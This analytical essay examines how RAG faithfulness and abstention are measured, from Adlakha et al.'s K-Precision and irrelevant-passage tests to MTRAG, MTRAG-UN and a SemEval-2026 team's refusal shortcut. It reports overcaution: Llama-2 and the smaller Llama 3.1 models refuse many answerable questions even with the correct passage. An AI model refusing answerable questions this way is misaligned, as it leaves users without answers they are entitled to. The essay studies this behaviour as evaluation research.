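In 2025, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues at IBM published *MTRAG*, a test of RAG systems with 842 questions from 110 conversations. One of its main scores, which they credit to Adlakha and colleagues, is the harmonic mean of BERTScore recall against the reference answer, BERTScore precision against the passages (Bert-K-Precision), and Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order.

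The credit is a little misleading, because Adlakha and colleagues tested all three parts but recommended none of them. They also urged researchers to stop reporting a single overall score. The precision version of BERTScore had a correlation of 23.1 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 49.8 for K-Precision. The recall version had a correlation of 38.8 with human judgments of correctness, compared with 60.0 for token recall.

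The composite may still suit *MTRAG*, where answers average 97 words. Long answers leave much more room for paraphrase, which BERTScore can detect but token matching can't. The original comparison mostly covered short factual answers, so its ranking of scores may not carry over.

Katsis and colleagues ran their own human evaluation, in which annotators compared answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the reference set on 159 tasks. These are the correlations with how often the annotators preferred an answer, shown here on a scale from −1 to 1.

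| Automatic score | Correlation with human preference |
|---|---|
| LLM judges comparing with the reference answer | 0.33 |
| Composite | 0.24 |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.01 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | −0.03 |
| Adapted MT-Bench judge | −0.17 |

RAGAS is a toolkit that uses a language model to check an answer's statements against the passages. Its low figure of 0.01 comes from a comparison with people's preferences, which are the wrong test for a faithfulness score, since people may prefer an answer because it is more complete or reads better. Annotators also rated faithfulness separately, from 1 to 4. In the preprint, Katsis and colleagues report correlations of 0.27 to 0.69 between those ratings and six automatic scores, and they single out RAGAS faithfulness and Bert-K-Precision as following the ratings well.

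The composite is also biased towards the human-written reference answers when used to compare them with the models' answers, because two of its three parts measure similarity to the reference answer. It gave the reference answers 0.87 and the two models 0.46 and 0.49, although the annotators' overall ratings were close, at 3.8 and 3.6 out of 4.

*MTRAG* also shows how much faithfulness depends on the passages. On a subset of 426 questions, the reference answers scored 0.86 on RAGAS when judged against the passages that annotators had selected, but 0.67 when judged against retrieved passages.

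Some newer scores don't measure whether the passages support the answer. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions and used the DeepEval toolkit to score faithfulness. The average score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, depending on the retrieval method, and 0.978 without passages. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval checks for contradictions with the passages, so an answer given without passages has nothing to contradict.

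By Adlakha's definition, an answer to a factual question can't be faithful without a passage to support it. Any such answer would score 0 on K-Precision. "Not contradicted" is a much weaker standard than "supported", and a reader who sees only "faithfulness" in a results table can't tell which standard was used. Bal and Puhan also used the same model to write the answers and to judge them, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

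LLM judges with the same instructions can disagree as well. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, scored RAG systems using RAGAS with GPT-5.1 as the judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 of the same examples, the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.44, with a kappa of 0.35. In a separate check, replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the scores but kept the four main system designs in the same order. Levy and colleagues also report that a comparison with two human annotators supported the RAGAS scores. They sensibly treat exact values as approximate and base their main conclusions on rankings. But a company can't use a ranking to find out what share of its assistant's answers are unsupported.

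## Do models know when the passage does not contain the answer?

The faithfulness tests so far gave the models a passage that should have contained the answer, but retrievers often return passages without it. Adlakha and colleagues treat a model's response to such passages as part of faithfulness, because a model that must rely only on them has to decline to answer. K-Precision is unsuitable for measuring this. An encyclopedia passage rarely contains the words "I don't know", so a refusal would score close to zero. The researchers therefore measured abstention separately.

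### An irrelevant passage and a control

For each question, the researchers took the retriever's ranked list of passages and gave the model only the passage ranked 1,001st. A passage that far down usually has some connection with the question but doesn't answer it. In early trials Flan-T5 and Alpaca never declined to answer, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages and could not be inferred from them. They counted the responses that contained this phrase or an equivalent such as "UNANSWERABLE", but didn't check whether the other responses were right.

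The added sentence might also make a model refuse too readily, so they repeated the test with the gold passage. This control is needed because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on the irrelevant passages. Subtracting the abstention rate on gold passages from the rate on irrelevant ones shows how well a model distinguishes the two. The difference is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random. These are the preprint's abstention rates in percent, with the differences calculated before rounding.

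| Dataset | Model | Irrelevant passage | Gold passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 67.2 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 98.5 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| | Llama-2 | 99.3 | 75.8 | 23.5 |
| | Alpaca | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | Flan-T5 | 77.1 | 1.6 | 75.6 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 98.5 | 26.4 | 72.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 99.2 | 77.0 | 22.2 |
| | Alpaca | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TopiOCQA | Flan-T5 | 40.8 | 7.7 | 33.1 |
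| | GPT-3.5 | 88.2 | 32.4 | 55.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 87.6 | 61.8 | 25.8 |
| | Alpaca | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Llama-2 refused irrelevant passages most often on two of the three datasets, but it also refused about three quarters of the questions in those datasets when it had the gold passage. Flan-T5 had the largest gap between its refusal rates with irrelevant and gold passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose training questions had been used to train it. On TopiOCQA, which it had not been trained on, it answered most of the questions it should have refused. Alpaca almost never followed the instruction to refuse, and did so on about two of the 3,610 questions in Natural Questions.

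The preprint describes this pattern as a trade-off between handling relevant and irrelevant passages well, but some models were better than others at telling the two apart. On TopiOCQA, GPT-3.5 beat Llama-2 with both kinds of passage. On the other two datasets, GPT-3.5 was less than one point behind Llama-2 with irrelevant passages, and its refusal rate with gold passages was 28 and 51 points lower.

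In the published version, GPT-3.5 abstained on 98.4% of the irrelevant passages for Natural Questions and 47.4% of the gold ones, a difference of 51.0 percentage points. Flan-T5's difference is again 67.2 and Alpaca's is 0, but Llama-2's rises to 40.0. Llama-2 must therefore have abstained on at most 60% of questions with gold passages, compared with 76% before. The higher limit on response length probably did not cause this drop, since a longer response has more room for a phrase that counts as abstaining.

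### Some of the gold passages were not gold

The control for Natural Questions is unreliable because 11 of the 50 gold passages in the preprint's human evaluation were irrelevant. If that sample is typical, a perfect model would have abstained on about 22% of the gold passages. Flan-T5 abstained on 24.8% of them.

A rough correction is possible if one assumes that each model refused these bad passages as often as it refused the irrelevant ones. With i as the abstention rate on irrelevant passages and g as the rate on gold ones, the rate of wrong refusals is

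(g − 0.22i) / 0.78

This gives 6% for Flan-T5, 34% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Llama-2. These figures are uncertain, because a sample of 50 is compatible with anything from about 13% to 35% bad passages. The correction may also be too large. Even the bad gold passages matched a keyword search, so they probably look more relevant than passage number 1,001, and models may refuse fewer of them. After the correction, GPT-3.5 still seems to have refused about a third of the questions it could have answered. Annotators rejected only three of 50 passages on HotpotQA and one of 50 on TopiOCQA, so bad passages explain few of its refusals there.

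Some of the refusals that the preprint lists as failures are defensible. Flan-T5 replied "I don't know" when asked who had a baby at 100 in the Bible. The reference answers are Sarah and Abraham, but the printed extract mentions only "a ninety year old having a baby". GPT-3.5 declined to give the cost of the film *The Blues Brothers*. Its passage mentions a "supposedly final" budget of $17.5 million, followed by a joke that the production had already spent that much. Another refusal was clearly wrong. The question asked when the president whom Roger Egeberg served was in office, and the passages place Egeberg in the Nixon administration and give the dates of Nixon's presidency.

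The test with irrelevant passages also treats correct and incorrect answers alike. Asked for another name for Mars and given a passage about dust storms, Flan-T5 answered that it was the Red Planet. This is true, but the answer must have come from the model's training. Asked who played the Colorado Kid in *Rio Bravo*, the model took the name Jim J. Bullock from its passage, which is wrong, since Bullock was four when the film came out. Both answers count as failures to abstain, which is consistent with the study's definition of faithfulness, although only the second would mislead anyone.

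### What the instruction costs

Adlakha and colleagues also added the one-sentence instruction to the prompt in the ordinary setup, with several retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, this raised GPT-3.5's K-Precision from 81.50 to 96.27 but cut its recall by about two fifths, from 57.98 to 34.10.

Scoring "I don't know" as faithful explains part of the gain in K-Precision, but not all of it. If each abstention counts as 100 on K-Precision and 0 on recall, GPT-3.5 must have answered at least 34.1% of the questions to reach its recall. Even if it abstained on all the others, its answers must have averaged at least 89 on K-Precision for the overall figure to reach 96.27. The instruction either made GPT-3.5 keep closer to its passages or led it to abstain where its answers had strayed furthest from them.

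By the study's definition, GPT-3.5 was right to withhold any answer that the passages didn't support, even if it could have answered correctly without them. The retriever missed the gold passage for most questions, so there were probably many such cases.

### Does the test catch copying?

Adlakha and colleagues concede that recall and K-Precision are easy to cheat. A model that pasted all its passages into its response would get 100 on K-Precision, and full recall whenever the passages contained the reference answer. GPT-4, when used to judge correctness, might also accept such a response, because its instructions allowed extra information. They say their test with irrelevant passages would heavily penalize such a model.

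This test exposes a model that copies blindly, since it would never abstain. But a developer could easily cheat by adding a rule that pastes the passage if it shares enough words with the question and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Passages from rank 1,001 are probably easy to recognize this way. Passages that a retriever ranks near the top but that don't contain the answer would be a harder test.

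Failing the test doesn't show that a model copies. Alpaca failed it completely, although around 30% of its words on Natural Questions came from outside the gold passage. People reading the responses would notice copying at once. A limit on length would also catch it more directly than the test does, but would bring back some of the penalty on wordy answers that recall was meant to remove.

### Abstention in newer tests

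Katsis and colleagues account for abstention in every score in *MTRAG*, their 2025 test of RAG conversations. An LLM judge with an accuracy of over 97% first determines whether the model abstained. The score then depends on both that result and whether the documents contain an answer to the question.

| Question | Model gives a full or partial answer | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly answerable | Ordinary score | 0 |
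| Unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

This rule penalizes both invented answers and excessive caution, but the average depends on how many questions are unanswerable. *MTRAG* has only 55 such questions. The main comparison used 426 tasks with at most two relevant passages each, which should include all 55, since unanswerable questions have no relevant passages. A model that never abstained would then have been right about answerability 87% of the time. Seven of the nine models scored between 86% and 89% when given the passages that annotators had selected, so these scores are very little help in judging whether the models could recognize an unanswerable question. The two smaller Llama 3.1 models scored 78% and 71% because they refused too many answerable questions, much as Llama-2 had done.

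Katsis and colleagues found that scores dropped dramatically on the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model did poorly, but still much better than models from other families. The two smaller Llama models scored even higher, but only because they declined to answer so often in general.

A year later, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) found some progress. In *MTRAG-UN*, they tested newer models on 666 conversations with a larger share of unanswerable and partly answerable questions, 28% instead of 15%. Most models still did worse on the unanswerable ones, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models often abstained, which the researchers call "a stark improvement". Excessive caution probably doesn't explain this, at least for the larger GPT-OSS model, which also had the best overall scores. But the comparison followed the *MTRAG* setup, in which models receive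 no passages for unanswerable questions. It is easier to notice that there are no passages than that a plausible passage doesn't answer the question. These models are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

### A prize-winning shortcut

The same weakness affected a competition based on *MTRAG*, Task 8 of SemEval-2026, which is part of an annual series of contests for language-processing systems. In *MTRAGEval*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues planned separate contests for retrieving passages, answering from passages supplied by the organisers, and doing both. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that placed first of 26 teams in the contest with supplied passages. Seven language models each wrote a response, and GPT-4o-mini picked the one it judged most faithful. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the organisers'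 best baseline.

The organisers had announced on IBM's *MTRAGEval* page that they would not tell participants which questions were answerable. But all 97 unanswerable questions came without passages, so participants could identify them. When a question had no passages, the team's program replaced the models' output with "I don't have an answer", which earned a perfect score on all 97. According to the team's breakdown, this rule contributed 0.23 of the total, while the remaining questions averaged only about 0.71.

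Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the shortcut was not the main reason for their success, because their system also beat the best single model on answerable questions, though only by 0.785 to 0.782. They acknowledge the flaw and recommend adding distractor passages to the unanswerable questions. Adlakha and colleagues had already tested models with such passages in 2023.

Some models failed even this easy version without the rule. The team tested three of its models on the unanswerable questions after showing them worked examples, one of which had no passages and ended in a refusal. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 79% of the questions, the team's own small model on 54% and Qwen2.5-32B on only 24%.

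The prompt mattered as much as it had for GPT-3.5. When the team revised its instructions to encourage the most helpful answer possible, the score on a small validation set fell from 0.757 to 0.648, mainly because the models stopped abstaining. The prompt the team kept told four of the models to copy phrases word for word from the documents. This is a mild form of the copying that Adlakha and colleagues worried about, and it raises overlap scores.

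### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Distractor passages would make the labels harder to get right. In *MTRAG-UN*, a question counts as unanswerable if the annotator could find no relevant passage. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that annotators' search tools can miss relevant text, especially for broad questions. A better retriever might find that text, and a model that answered correctly from it would score 0. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) argues that incomplete relevance judgments distort the evaluation of abstention in conversational RAG. Natural Questions had a similar problem, in that correct refusals were counted as errors when an irrelevant passage was labelled as gold.

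A passage can also contain a wrong answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), from Reddy's group, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 readily followed the text it was given when that text contradicted what it had learned in training. This is faithful in Adlakha and colleagues' sense, but a false passage can then lead the model to a false answer. An abstention test wouldn't detect this, because the passage appears to answer the question.

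Many real questions call for a partial answer or a request for clarification. When the documents covered only part of a question, the responses that the winning system took from Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.64 on faithfulness, compared with 0.96 on fully answerable questions, though there were only 32 partial cases. Other questions are too vague to answer, such as one about the daily limit for hunting "the animal" in California, which didn't name an animal. The system listed the limits for many species, when it should have asked which one the user meant. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models generally did badly on such questions because they picked a plausible interpretation and answered it, even though the prompt told them to ask for clarification.
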